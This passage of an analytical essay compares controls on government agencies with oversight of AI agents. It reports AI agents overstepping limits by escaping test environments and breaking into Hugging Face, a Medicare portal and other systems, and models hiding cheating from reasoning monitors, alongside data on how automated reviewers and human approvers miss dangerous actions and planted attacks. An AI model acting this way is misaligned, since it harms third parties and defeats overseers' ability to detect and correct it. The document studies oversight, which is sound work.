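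## Field and laboratory experiments on inspection and reporting

Randomly assigning who is subject to a control avoids much of what makes court win rates hard to interpret. Nobody does this with federal agencies and their statutes, so the experiments study road builders, pollution auditors, factories and students.

### Government auditors and villagers in Java

Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) came close to testing police patrols directly against fire alarms. He studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel under a national programme. A typical village received about $8,800, more than its usual annual budget, and an elected team of villagers bought the materials and hired the workers. The team could steal by claiming for rocks that never arrived or by billing the programme for work that neighbours had done for free.

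Villages normally faced about a 4 percent chance of a government audit. In a random selection of subdistricts, 283 villages learned before construction that auditors would certainly come and would read their findings aloud at a public meeting. The other 325 villages faced the usual chance of an audit.

Olken also tried to strengthen monitoring by villagers. The programme already required each team to explain its spending at three open meetings, but Javanese villagers rarely attend a meeting without a written invitation, and the village head normally decides whom to invite. In 199 randomly chosen villages, Olken had 300 or 500 invitations sent out before each meeting. In another 202, an anonymous comment form came with the invitation, and a member of his staff read a summary of the replies at the meeting.

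To measure theft, engineers dug ten holes in each finished road and estimated how much material it contained. Olken used these estimates, along with local prices and wages, to estimate the road's cost, which he compared with the team's accounts. He also built four short test roads to learn how much material is lost without any theft.

| Control added | What Olken measured | Missing without it | Missing with it |
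|---|---|---|---|
| Certain audit | Main road costs | 27.7% | 19.2% |
| Invitations | Main road costs | 25.2% | 23.0% |
| Invitations | Unskilled labour only | 36.9% | 18.0% |
| Invitations and comment forms | Main road costs | 25.2% | 22.8% |
| The same, handed out by neighbourhood heads | Main road costs | 25.2% | 27.8% |
| The same, sent home through schools | Main road costs | 25.2% | 17.9% |

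The audits cut missing spending by about eight percentage points, or almost a third. In one version of the analysis, the reduction for roads alone is under five points, but the estimate stays near nine when Olken includes drains, retaining walls and similar works. The threat of an audit seems to have caused the reduction, since the engineers measured the roads before the final round of audits, and villages already audited during construction did no better than villages still waiting for an audit.

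Almost a fifth of the money still went missing in villages that were certain of an audit. The auditors found some fault in 90 percent of villages, but mostly in procedure, such as missing receipts, and they almost never had enough evidence to prosecute anyone. Officials had more to fear from their neighbours, and where the village head faced re-election within two years, the audits cut missing spending to about 6 percent. So the audits worked partly by informing outsiders who could punish officials.

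The audits may also have shifted favouritism into hiring, which the auditors did not check. Relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work in audited villages, against an average of 30 percent for all households. Olken thinks this was probably a lesser form of corruption, but he can't rule out that officials hired relatives because they trusted them to work hard.

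The added ways for villagers to raise complaints achieved much less. Attendance rose by about 40 percent and villagers returned about 140 completed forms per meeting, but only 3 percent of meetings took serious action, such as demanding money back or replacing a supplier. The comment forms raised that share by 1.5 percentage points. Olken calculates that even if every such action had ended all theft in the village, missing spending would have fallen by less than one percentage point.

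Invitations did reduce the theft of wages. A worker who found that the team had billed for his unpaid labour could claim the money for himself, whereas each villager lost only a little from missing rocks. Materials made up more than two thirds of the road's cost, so total losses barely changed. Villagers seem to have known at least as much about missing materials as about missing wages, which suggests that they lacked a motive to complain rather than information. Disorganised consumers have the same problem in Bawn's account of regulation.

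The comment forms worked only when they bypassed the village government. Forms distributed by neighbourhood heads came back more favourable, although more money was missing in those villages, so the heads had probably given them to supporters of the project. Here the people under supervision, rather than legislators, had biased the procedure.

The audits cost about $335 per village and prevented about $468 of theft. That result should carry over best to grants, purchasing and benefit payments, where an inspector can compare money spent with goods delivered, whereas a physical inspection cannot show whether a pollution standard departs from what Congress wanted. Olken measured the effect of additional alarms in a programme that already had open meetings and a complaints office. He followed one round of construction, and he warns that officials who meet the same auditors repeatedly may learn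 to bribe them.

### Auditors paid by the polluters

Olken's auditors worked for the central government. In many other systems, including company accounting and credit ratings, the auditor works for the business it audits. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied such a system in the Indian state of Gujarat in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996 the state's high court had required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the regulator. Plants could shop around for a lenient auditor. They paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably weren't taking all the samples.

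Duflo and colleagues sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat the measurements at the same places. The auditors had reported that 93 percent of plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59 percent exceeded it. Most of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, presumably because such readings attract less attention than very low ones.

The experiment covered 473 plants in the state's two largest industrial regions, and about half of them entered a reformed system for two years. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. The college engineers rechecked a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

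In Lupia and McCubbins's terms, the first two changes gave the auditor less reason to share the plant's interests, and the others added a check and a penalty. Under the old system, the regulator could already strike off a dishonest auditor, but almost nobody repeated the measurements, so an auditor ran little risk of getting caught.

Under the old system, the share of readings within the legal limit was 29 percentage points higher in the auditors' reports than in the engineers' measurements. The reform cut this gap to about 5 points. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at plants under the reformed one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

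Plants in the reformed system also polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. This fits the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for extreme violations. In the year before the study, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten. The estimate is somewhat fragile because it depends partly on very high readings at a few plants outside the reform. Capping the top 1 percent of readings roughly halves the effect, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were real.

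The four changes came as a package, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. Reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing. In January 2015 the regulator issued new guidelines based on the study, according to *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution* by IGC, which helped to fund the experiment. The guidelines kept random assignment, independent fees and random rechecking.

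National agencies that rely on paid auditors could copy most of this design. Congress has less control over the lobbies that report to it on agencies, since it can't assign the Sierra Club to a rule at random or set the coal association's fee. The researchers could also settle a disagreement by sending a second engineer to the same chimney, but there is no similar way to check a forecast of how many lives a rule will save.

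### Inspections at random and by choice

A rule that every plant must receive a certain number of inspections is a narrow grant to the inspectors. If they can decide which plants to visit, they may use that discretion to catch the worst polluters or to leave their friends alone. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a second experiment, run alongside the first, that doubled the inspection rate for a random group of plants and required the regulator to assign the extra inspections at random.

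Compliance rose only slightly. In a 2014 version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues report that plants in this group were more than twice as likely to be inspected and cited, but that the regulator was no more likely to find extreme polluters. Judged only by the number of inspections and citations, the program would have looked like a great success. Duflo and colleagues also estimate that an average inspection in this group cost a plant about half as much as an ordinary one, because ordinary inspections went to extreme polluters more often.

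Duflo and colleagues built a statistical model of how the regulator and the plants responded to each other to estimate the value of discretion. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year but might make ten visits a year to those it expected to pollute most. In the model, inspections that the regulator chooses reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. They also find that the regulator knew little about how much each plant polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

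Both findings can be true, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one plant in ten is an extreme polluter, and an inspection removes 20 units of pollution there and none elsewhere. A random inspection then removes 2 units on average. An inspector who picks an extreme polluter 30 percent of the time removes an average of 6 units per inspection, three times as much, but one with perfect information would remove 20.

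The threefold figure comes from a simulation, not a comparison of two randomly chosen groups, so it is less certain than the finding that random inspections did little. It also depends on the regulator wanting to catch heavy polluters. If inspectors took bribes to avoid those plants, random visits could reduce pollution more than targeted ones. Apart from any effect on pollution, a modest random sample would show an overseer how common violations are, which the results of targeted visits alone can't do. A legislature deciding how to monitor a national agency might reasonably want some of both kinds of inspection.

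### Whose advice people follow

The Gujarat auditors responded to checks and penalties, but someone also has to decide whether to believe a report. Lupia and McCubbins tested this part of their theory in the laboratory and described the results in their 1998 book *The Democratic Dilemma*. Students predicted coin tosses they couldn't see, after a speaker advised them to choose heads or tails. Some speakers earned money when the student predicted correctly and others when the student was wrong. In some rounds, the speaker faced a penalty for lying or a chance that the truth would be revealed.

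The underlying model, which Lupia (2004) presents in a set of slides, resembles the earlier model of a legislature and an interest group, except that the listener is also unsure whether the speaker knows anything useful. Suppose the speaker knows how the coin fell and has an 80 percent chance of sharing the student's interests. If a hostile speaker always lies, a student who follows the advice is right 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The advice becomes worthless when the chance of shared interests falls to 50 percent.

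The students mostly behaved as the model predicted. They tended to follow a speaker who gained from their success, or who faced a large enough penalty or a high enough chance of being checked, and to disregard one who had every reason to mislead them.

Later experiments used two experts who competed for the subjects' trust. In *When Does Expert Testimony Improve Jurors' Decisions?*, penalties for lying and threats of verification helped both skilled and unskilled subjects and closed the gap between them. Letting the experts exchange reasons had a similar effect. Small penalties and low chances of verification could close the gap as well as large ones did.

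That last finding doesn't follow from a simple calculation of gains and losses. In the pollution example, a small expected penalty deterred only the less profitable of a lobby's two lies. The laboratory experts may have had little to gain by lying, or may have disliked being exposed as liars. A lobbyist with millions of dollars at stake could easily accept a small risk of embarrassment.

The coin-toss experiments also made the listener's task easier than a legislator's. The experimenters knew the right answer and explained the speaker's incentives, so students could tell when to be suspicious. A legislator often has to guess who pays for an advocacy group and whether anyone will check its figures. The experiments are good evidence that ordinary people can use information about a speaker's incentives, but much weaker evidence that legislators usually have that information.

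### Expecting to explain a decision

To test whether a duty to give reasons makes people think harder, psychologists have told some participants, chosen at random, that they will have to justify a judgment to someone else. Lerner and Tetlock's (1999) review of this research, *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, found that accountability could reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse.

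Accountability encourages careful and self-critical thought mainly when people learn of it before they form an opinion. The audience should also be well informed, interested in accuracy and entitled to ask for reasons, and its own views should be unknown. People who know what the audience thinks tend to shift toward its views. When people have already committed themselves, having to give reasons makes them defend what they did. If Martin Shapiro is right that agencies decide first and justify later, a duty to explain should help them least.

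Trying harder won't teach people a rule of statistics they don't know. Expecting questions also makes some errors worse, because people try to use all the information they have, even what is irrelevant. An agency that must respond to every significant comment faces a similar temptation.

Lerner and Tetlock also distinguish process accountability, where a reviewer asks how someone reached a decision, from outcome accountability, where the reviewer asks whether it turned out well. People who answer for their process tend to weigh alternatives more even-handedly, while people who answer only for outcomes are more inclined to defend a failing choice. This difference favours courts that ask whether an agency considered the evidence over committees that call hearings after a disaster. The official in the earlier drug example would approve more good drugs if Congress judged her reasoning instead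 of waiting for someone to be hurt.

But laboratory experiments may overstate the benefits of process accountability. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews the experiments that favour it and also points out gaps in that research. One likely difficulty is that participants justify only a few fresh judgments, whereas an organisation answers for the same process every year and can learn to produce the paperwork without the thought. Olken's data are a little reassuring, because villages that scored better on the auditors' administrative checklist had less money missing. The auditors' scores for the physical state of the road showed no such link. The records were informative in a first round of audits that were certain to take place, but they might become less so once every team knew what the auditors wanted to see.

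*Do the Right Thing* studied professionals from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about advertising copy. The effects of accountability differed considerably from those in earlier laboratory studies. Accountability didn't always lead the professionals to stress the most accurate information, and it could lead them to stress whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to.

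National officials probably resemble the advertising professionals more than they resemble students with an unknown audience. An official who drafts a rule usually can't know which judges will review it, so in that respect a court resembles the audience that Lerner and Tetlock recommend. The same official knows what the president wants and which committee chairs are watching. The experiments therefore support review by judges more than review by OIRA, at least as a way to make officials think harder, provided officials expect the review before they make up their minds.

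## Tests of human and automated review of AI actions

An AI agent can attempt the same task thousands of times and leave a record of every step, so testers can measure how often a reviewer catches a bad action much more precisely than Olken could measure theft from road projects. Most of the tests below concern coding agents, which write software by running commands on a user's computer. A user who asks such an agent to tidy up a project also lets it decide what to delete, often without realizing it.

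### Matching the controls

Legal scholars have compared AI agents with people who act for private clients and with government agencies. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, starts from agency law, the private law on people who act for others. His example is a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction leaves open what to sell, to whom and by what means, so the agent has wide discretion whether or not the user meant to grant it. Kolt thinks AI agents often do harm through incompetence, whereas the law mostly addresses disloyalty. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) is more cautious about the comparison and treats agency law as a list of harms to avoid, not as rules to apply directly.

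*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws on administrative law, which requires procedures and reasons to make up for what overseers don't know. Overseers of AI systems are in a similar position. Citing McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes procedure as a substitute for aligning officials' goals with the statute's. Caputo argues that an AI system would need less procedure if developers could verify its goals directly.

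| Control on an agency | Counterpart for an AI agent | Where the comparison breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow grant, such as a detailed statute | Limited permissions, such as a list of allowed commands | Software can make a forbidden action impossible, while a statute only makes it unlawful |
| Required procedure, such as notice and comment | Approval before an action | A rule takes months, while an agent may ask for approval hundreds of times a day, and usually only the user hears of it |
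| Police patrol | Reading a sample of the agent's logs | The logs can be complete, but the reader may not understand them |
| Fire alarm | Reports from people the agent's actions affect | Those people may not know that an AI agent acted, or on whose behalf |
| Duty to give reasons | The model's written reasoning and explanations | Testers can rerun the decision to check the explanation, which nobody can do with an official |

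Limited permissions are the most reliable of these controls, but they take the most work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a sandbox, which seals the agent off from the rest of the computer and the network, as safe but high-maintenance, because the user has to configure each new ability. The user also has to write down things a human assistant would already know. According to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), managers rely on values and habits that employees absorb at work, and they can correct misunderstandings in conversation, but for an AI agent they have to make those values and habits explicit beforehand.

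### Approving one action at a time

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the user by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93 percent of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) later put the share at 97 percent.

A high approval rate doesn't show that the reviewer is careless. OIRA also returns very few rules, and most of an agent's commands are harmless. The same users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code showed them before it started work, so they were clearly reading the plans, though they may have judged them more on taste than on danger.

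Anthropic tested attention by paying 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks in a practice environment. Partway through each session, one request for approval showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. They had no projects of their own at risk, so developers at work might do better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was about to replace these requests with an automated reviewer. Still, the drop in refusals within sessions is hard to explain except by fatigue or habit.

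Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes a study in which experienced users let the agent work alone for longer but interrupted it more often. According to an anonymous summary of the study on jc-aiwiki, the share of sessions with automatic approval rises from about 20 percent among new users to over 40 percent among experienced users, and the interruption rate rises from 5 to about 9 percent. Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, distinguishes auditing afterwards, monitoring in real time and steering. Experienced Claude Code users seem to be moving toward monitoring and steering, which work only if users notice a mistake while they can still undo it.

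Anthropic found that 62 percent of users had at some point switched off all approval requests or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. When a federal agency skips notice and comment, an agent escapes a control that Congress imposed on it. These users are principals giving up their own control, presumably because the interruptions are a greater burden to them than the loss they expect from a bad command, which corresponds to a high *k* in the substitution test.

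### Automated reviewers

In Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, a second AI model decides whether each risky action may go ahead. Actions that only read files, and edits inside the user's project, mostly skip this review. A fast filter checks the rest and errs on the side of blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model examines it again with more careful reasoning. When the model blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user.

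Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' agents, 52 real actions that went beyond what the user authorised, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside.

| Reviewer | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Real unauthorised actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter, then careful review | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

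If an agent takes 100,000 actions and 100 of them are dangerous, the full review stops 83 of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocks about 400 harmless ones. The filter alone stops 93 but wrongly blocks about 8,500. Most of the full review's blocks are therefore false alarms too, but after a false alarm the agent usually needs only one more attempt.

The 17 percent figure rests on about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the sample leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Courts face the same difficulty when they decide whether a vague phrase in a statute authorises an agency's action.

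The automated reviewer also judged the 1,053 dangerous commands from the experiment, and Anthropic reports that it blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, and the testers refused six that it allowed. A tester and the reviewer together would have caught 943, barely more than the reviewer alone. The testers refused 15 percent of the commands that the reviewer blocked but only 5 percent of those it allowed, so the two tended to miss the same commands.

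Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each one for harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Serious unintended harm appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

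Automated review looks less reliable in hostile tests. Apollo Research, a safety company working with Anthropic, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside test in which the reviewer missed 81 percent of the risky actions across 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. The two tests measure different things, and both produced higher miss rates than a user would see on an ordinary day. But ambiguity is common in real instructions, and no published test shows how often an agent in everyday use faces a case as unclear as those 128.

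Choosing a different agent can matter more than adding a reviewer. In tests Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, with instructions planted to turn an agent against its user. Against three of Anthropic's models, 0.09 percent of attempts succeeded without a reviewer and none succeeded with auto mode on. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own coding tool, 19 percent succeeded with full access and 5.8 percent with an automated reviewer, a reduction of about two thirds. OpenAI has since released a new version of that reviewer.

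Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code in August 2026, and in October announced the same change for most of its other apps. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, although its experiment suggests they will need to be more attentive than the testers were.

### Two opposed advocates

A reviewer who can't judge an answer alone may do better after hearing two AI systems argue for opposite sides. Researchers call this debate and usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer. Debate resembles a legislature relying on rival lobbies. In the earlier pollution example, hearing both lobbies was better than hearing one, but only if they could prove their claims.

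*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. Each person chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject, such as the safety of "mirror life", then read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. About half the participants began with a mistaken general view of the subject. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change that could be due to chance.

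The first result is encouraging but modest, since random guessing would be right half the time. Lupia and McCubbins's coin-toss model would predict the second result, because the researchers had the adviser argue for the true and the false statement equally often.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar pattern for claims about COVID-19. Debate raised people's accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent. Among people who began with mainstream scientific views, a single adviser lowered accuracy from 63.4 to 55.9 percent. A persuasive adviser can therefore make a well-informed reviewer less accurate.

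Automated oversight needs AI judges, and debate helped them much less than it helped human judges. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though chance could explain the fall. Most other settings showed no comparable gain. The models started with much higher accuracy than the people, so they had less room to improve.

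Earlier studies, as Carro and colleagues summarise them, also disagree. Debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, but without that advantage it did not consistently beat a judge who simply answered the question. This fits the lobbying example if debaters who have the text can quote evidence that the other side has to answer.

Some weak judges may do better if the two advisers cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two AI advisers work through their differences step by step instead of arguing to win. Compared with debate, the weakest judges gained 6.3 percent on average, while stronger judges lost 3.7 and 2.8 percent. However, advisers with the same blind spot could agree on the same mistake, and a judge too weak to follow their argument would not notice it.

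### What written reasoning reveals

Many current models write out intermediate steps, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps resemble an agency's record, and Caputo connects the two through the *Chenery* rule. He suggests that by monitoring this reasoning, overseers might one day be more confident that a model's stated grounds are its real ones than they can be about an official's.

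How much a reviewer can learn from a model's written reasoning depends on whether the written steps are the ones that produced the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, slipped hints about the answer into test questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 percent. In the other cases, a reader would have found a plausible argument that left out the deciding factor, much as the judges in the census case did before the internal documents came out. Both models date from early 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

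A model's written reasoning can help reviewers even when it is incomplete. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, found that an automated monitor caught far more cheating on programming tasks when it could read the model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions. But when the researchers also trained the model to avoid reasoning that the monitor flagged, the model eventually kept cheating without mentioning it in its reasoning. In 2025 Tomek Korbak and a large group of co-authors, some from AI developers, warned that models' reasoning might not stay readable, because further training or new model designs could move more of it out of the text.

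Anthropic gives its automated reviewer the user's messages and the agent's actions but removes the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. When engineers also showed the reviewer the explanations and the results of the agent's commands, it missed more unauthorised actions. It missed the fewest when it saw only the actions, without the user's messages, but then it blocked things the user had plainly asked for. A court reviewing an agency does roughly the reverse, judging the explanation and leaving much of the decision alone. Martin Shapiro's complaint about agencies' lawyers applies with more force to an AI agent that can produce a fluent justification in seconds.

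Caputo warns of the same problem when agencies use AI. A system that refuses a benefit claim may cite factors that played no part in the refusal. He recommends checking each citation against the record and testing the stated reasons against the system's behaviour in similar cases. If the stated reason is the claimant's income, an auditor can change only the income and run the case again. This test isn't possible for a human decision such as Wilbur Ross's about the census, which he justified by citing the Voting Rights Act.

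### Speed, records and identical mistakes

Notice and comment can work partly because a federal agency issues few enough rules for outsiders to read the ones that concern them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), an Australian analysis, argues that AI agents already act too fast and too often for any accountable official to review each act. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) write in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* that the tools to monitor agents in real time are not yet mature, although regulators and safety experts tend to assume that they are.

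However, complete records make patrols easier. A committee can sample only the work an agency wrote down, but a company can log every action its AI takes and draw a random sample. If one action in a thousand contains a particular error, a reader who always recognises it has a 95 percent chance of finding it at least once in a sample of 3,000. A reader with the 13.6 percent catch rate of Anthropic's testers would need a sample of about 22,000 for the same chance.

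An error in a model also tends to appear in every copy of it. Finding the error once can lead to a correction everywhere, while a hundred careless inspectors need a hundred corrections. Until someone finds it, however, every copy can repeat the harm. Caputo imagines a court that finds a flaw in a system deciding benefit claims. Setting aside every decision could leave millions of people waiting, including many whose claims the flaw never affected.

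A second reviewer also adds less protection when it makes the same mistakes as the first. If two reviewers each miss 11 percent of dangerous actions independently, about 1 percent will get past both. If they are copies of one model and fail on the same cases, 11 percent will. Kolt writes more generally that AI monitors are open to the same risks as the agents they watch. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, going from three AI judges to seven did not significantly improve accuracy. On panels of similar models, judges that alone had the right answer switched to a wrong one more often than judges that alone had the wrong answer corrected it.

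The gap in ability between reviewer and agent is the hardest difference to remedy. Judges know less than OSHA about lead, but they can call on experts who know as much as the agency. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) notes that people with doctorates score about 65 percent on a test of doctoral-level science, while the leading model scores about 94 percent, so on some subjects no human expert may be able to check the work unaided. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate succeeded most often for a given gap in ability, but all four succeeded less often as the stronger system improved.

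Caputo writes that his proposal for audited AI in government would fail if the resources needed for auditing grew as fast as the complexity of the systems, because the audits would then only add another layer to the procedures that agencies already follow. He thinks auditing needs could grow more slowly because checking an answer usually takes less work than producing it and auditors can reuse a test across many decisions.

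## Whether after-the-fact accountability can replace narrow permissions for AI agents

In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers without being asked to. Anyone who gives an agent wide permissions and plans to correct it later depends on noticing such actions quickly and being able to repair the damage. These incidents show how long people took to notice and how much they could repair.

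### The intrusions of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It ran them as agents without the safeguards of its public products, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, agents got out of that environment on July 8 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, between July 11 and 13.

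Hugging Face detected the attack first, through its own AI-assisted monitoring. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes an attack by AI agents whose owner the company could not identify. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, an alert about OpenAI's internal systems started a separate investigation. The next day, nine days after the break-in began, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored.

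OpenAI had earlier chances to stop this. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to the same kind of test, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On July 5 responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They shut it down, fixed the weaknesses they knew about and let testing resume on July 7. The alarms worked both times, but responders underestimated what they had found.

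Both companies could revoke stolen credentials and rebuild machines. But the agents had also downloaded four private code repositories and copied part of a private dataset into a public one, and deleting the public copy can't undo the disclosure if somebody has already read it.

On June 19, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending in Australia broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system, after failing to get non-public data from one agency. The victim noticed nothing that month. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had recorded the incident by August 12, after reviewing billions of past runs. It told the government on September 10, by email to an inbox for tips from the public. Staff opened the email the next afternoon, 84 days after the intrusion, and the prime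 minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent it.

The agent copied aggregate statistics and internal files but no personal information, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). The government could close the hole in its portal, but it had to trust OpenAI's account of what the agent took.

On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The disclosure came about three months after the earliest of those evaluations, in April. Anadolu Agency (July 2026) reported that a malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. The owners of those systems can remove the package, but they cannot undo whatever it did while it ran.

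The incidents happened during training or testing, so they probably overstate the danger from products in ordinary use. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, models attacked systems outside their task less than a hundredth as often when they had the tools and instructions of a public product. But the list includes only intrusions that somebody found.

### What checks afterwards need

In the earlier worked example, checks could replace a ceiling only if they caught enough decisions and undid enough of the damage, unless the prospect of being checked deterred the agent. For AI agents, this gives four conditions: somebody has to notice the harm, the harm has to be reversible, someone with something to lose has to bear the consequences, and review has to keep pace with the agents.

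| Condition | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody notices the harm | The victim within five days, OpenAI after nine | OpenAI after about 54 days, the victim after 84 |
| The harm is reversible | Credentials and machines, but not copied code and data | The security hole, but not copied files |
| Someone with something to lose bears the cost | OpenAI shut down the main model and rebuilt systems | OpenAI apologised, and Australia is not expected to penalise it |
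| Review keeps pace | The attack was over before OpenAI traced it | The review came almost two months later |

The fourth condition is harder to meet than it was for federal agencies. An agent that makes one harmful mistake a day will have made 54 by the time a review as slow as the Medicare one finds the first, but only two if the review takes two days. The amount of harm a reviewer prevents therefore depends on the speed of the review as well as on how well the reviewer recognises mistakes.

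OpenAI has since become faster. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors models in real time during testing. According to Infobae, he said this let OpenAI warn the New South Wales government about another unauthorised access within 48 hours. This does not address the second condition, because an agent can copy a database in much less than 48 hours.

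### Liability and safety rules

Economists have a standard way to decide between punishing harm and preventing it. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell compares legal liability, which makes people pay after they cause harm, with safety rules, which apply whether or not harm occurs. Narrow permissions for an AI agent resemble safety rules, and after-the-fact accountability resembles liability.

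Shavell names four considerations, two of which usually favour liability. A company often knows more than a regulator about its own risks and how to reduce them, so it should choose its own precautions. Lawsuits also cost something only when harm occurs, while inspectors must visit every company, careful or not. The other two considerations favour regulation. A company can't pay for harm that exceeds what it owns, and it may escape a lawsuit because nobody traces the harm to it, because each victim lost too little to sue, or because the evidence has gone.

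Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company could properly isolate its agents for $3 million a year and thereby remove a 1 percent yearly chance of an accident costing other people $1 billion. The expected harm is $10 million a year, so the precaution is well worth it.

| What the company faces | Its expected payment per year | Does it isolate its agents? |
|---|---|---|
| It pays for all harm | $10 million | Yes |
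| Victims trace one accident in four to the company | $2.5 million | No |
| The company owns only $200 million | $2 million | No |

A court could deal with the second case by making the company pay four times the harm when victims do catch it. Higher damages can't help in the third case, because the company has nothing more to lose. So liability is weakest for the harms people fear most from AI agents, which could exceed the worth of any company.

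A lawsuit by Hugging Face would have been more plausible, because the company was an identifiable victim with logs and engineers. But its chief executive said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its police report. In the Medicare portal case, liability would have depended almost entirely on OpenAI confessing.

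In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil tries to extend liability to harms too large to pay for. He proposes extra damages when an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have become a catastrophe, so that the company pays for the risk while it still has money. However, courts would have to estimate how likely the catastrophe was, and critics of hard look review doubt that judges can make that kind of technical judgment.

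Liability also has to fall on the right party. At Hugging Face, the same company had built the agents and was running them. When a customer runs another company's agent, the developer can blame the customer for careless instructions, and the customer can blame the developer for a careless agent. If the law doesn't settle in advance who is liable, both may spend too little on precautions.

Shavell thought a complete solution would generally use liability and regulation together. Applied to AI agents, his argument suggests that developers could be left to decide how an agent edits its user's own files, because the person harmed by a mistake is usually the one who gave permission and can see the result. But it supports fixed limits on an agent's access to other people's systems.

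### The case for wider permissions

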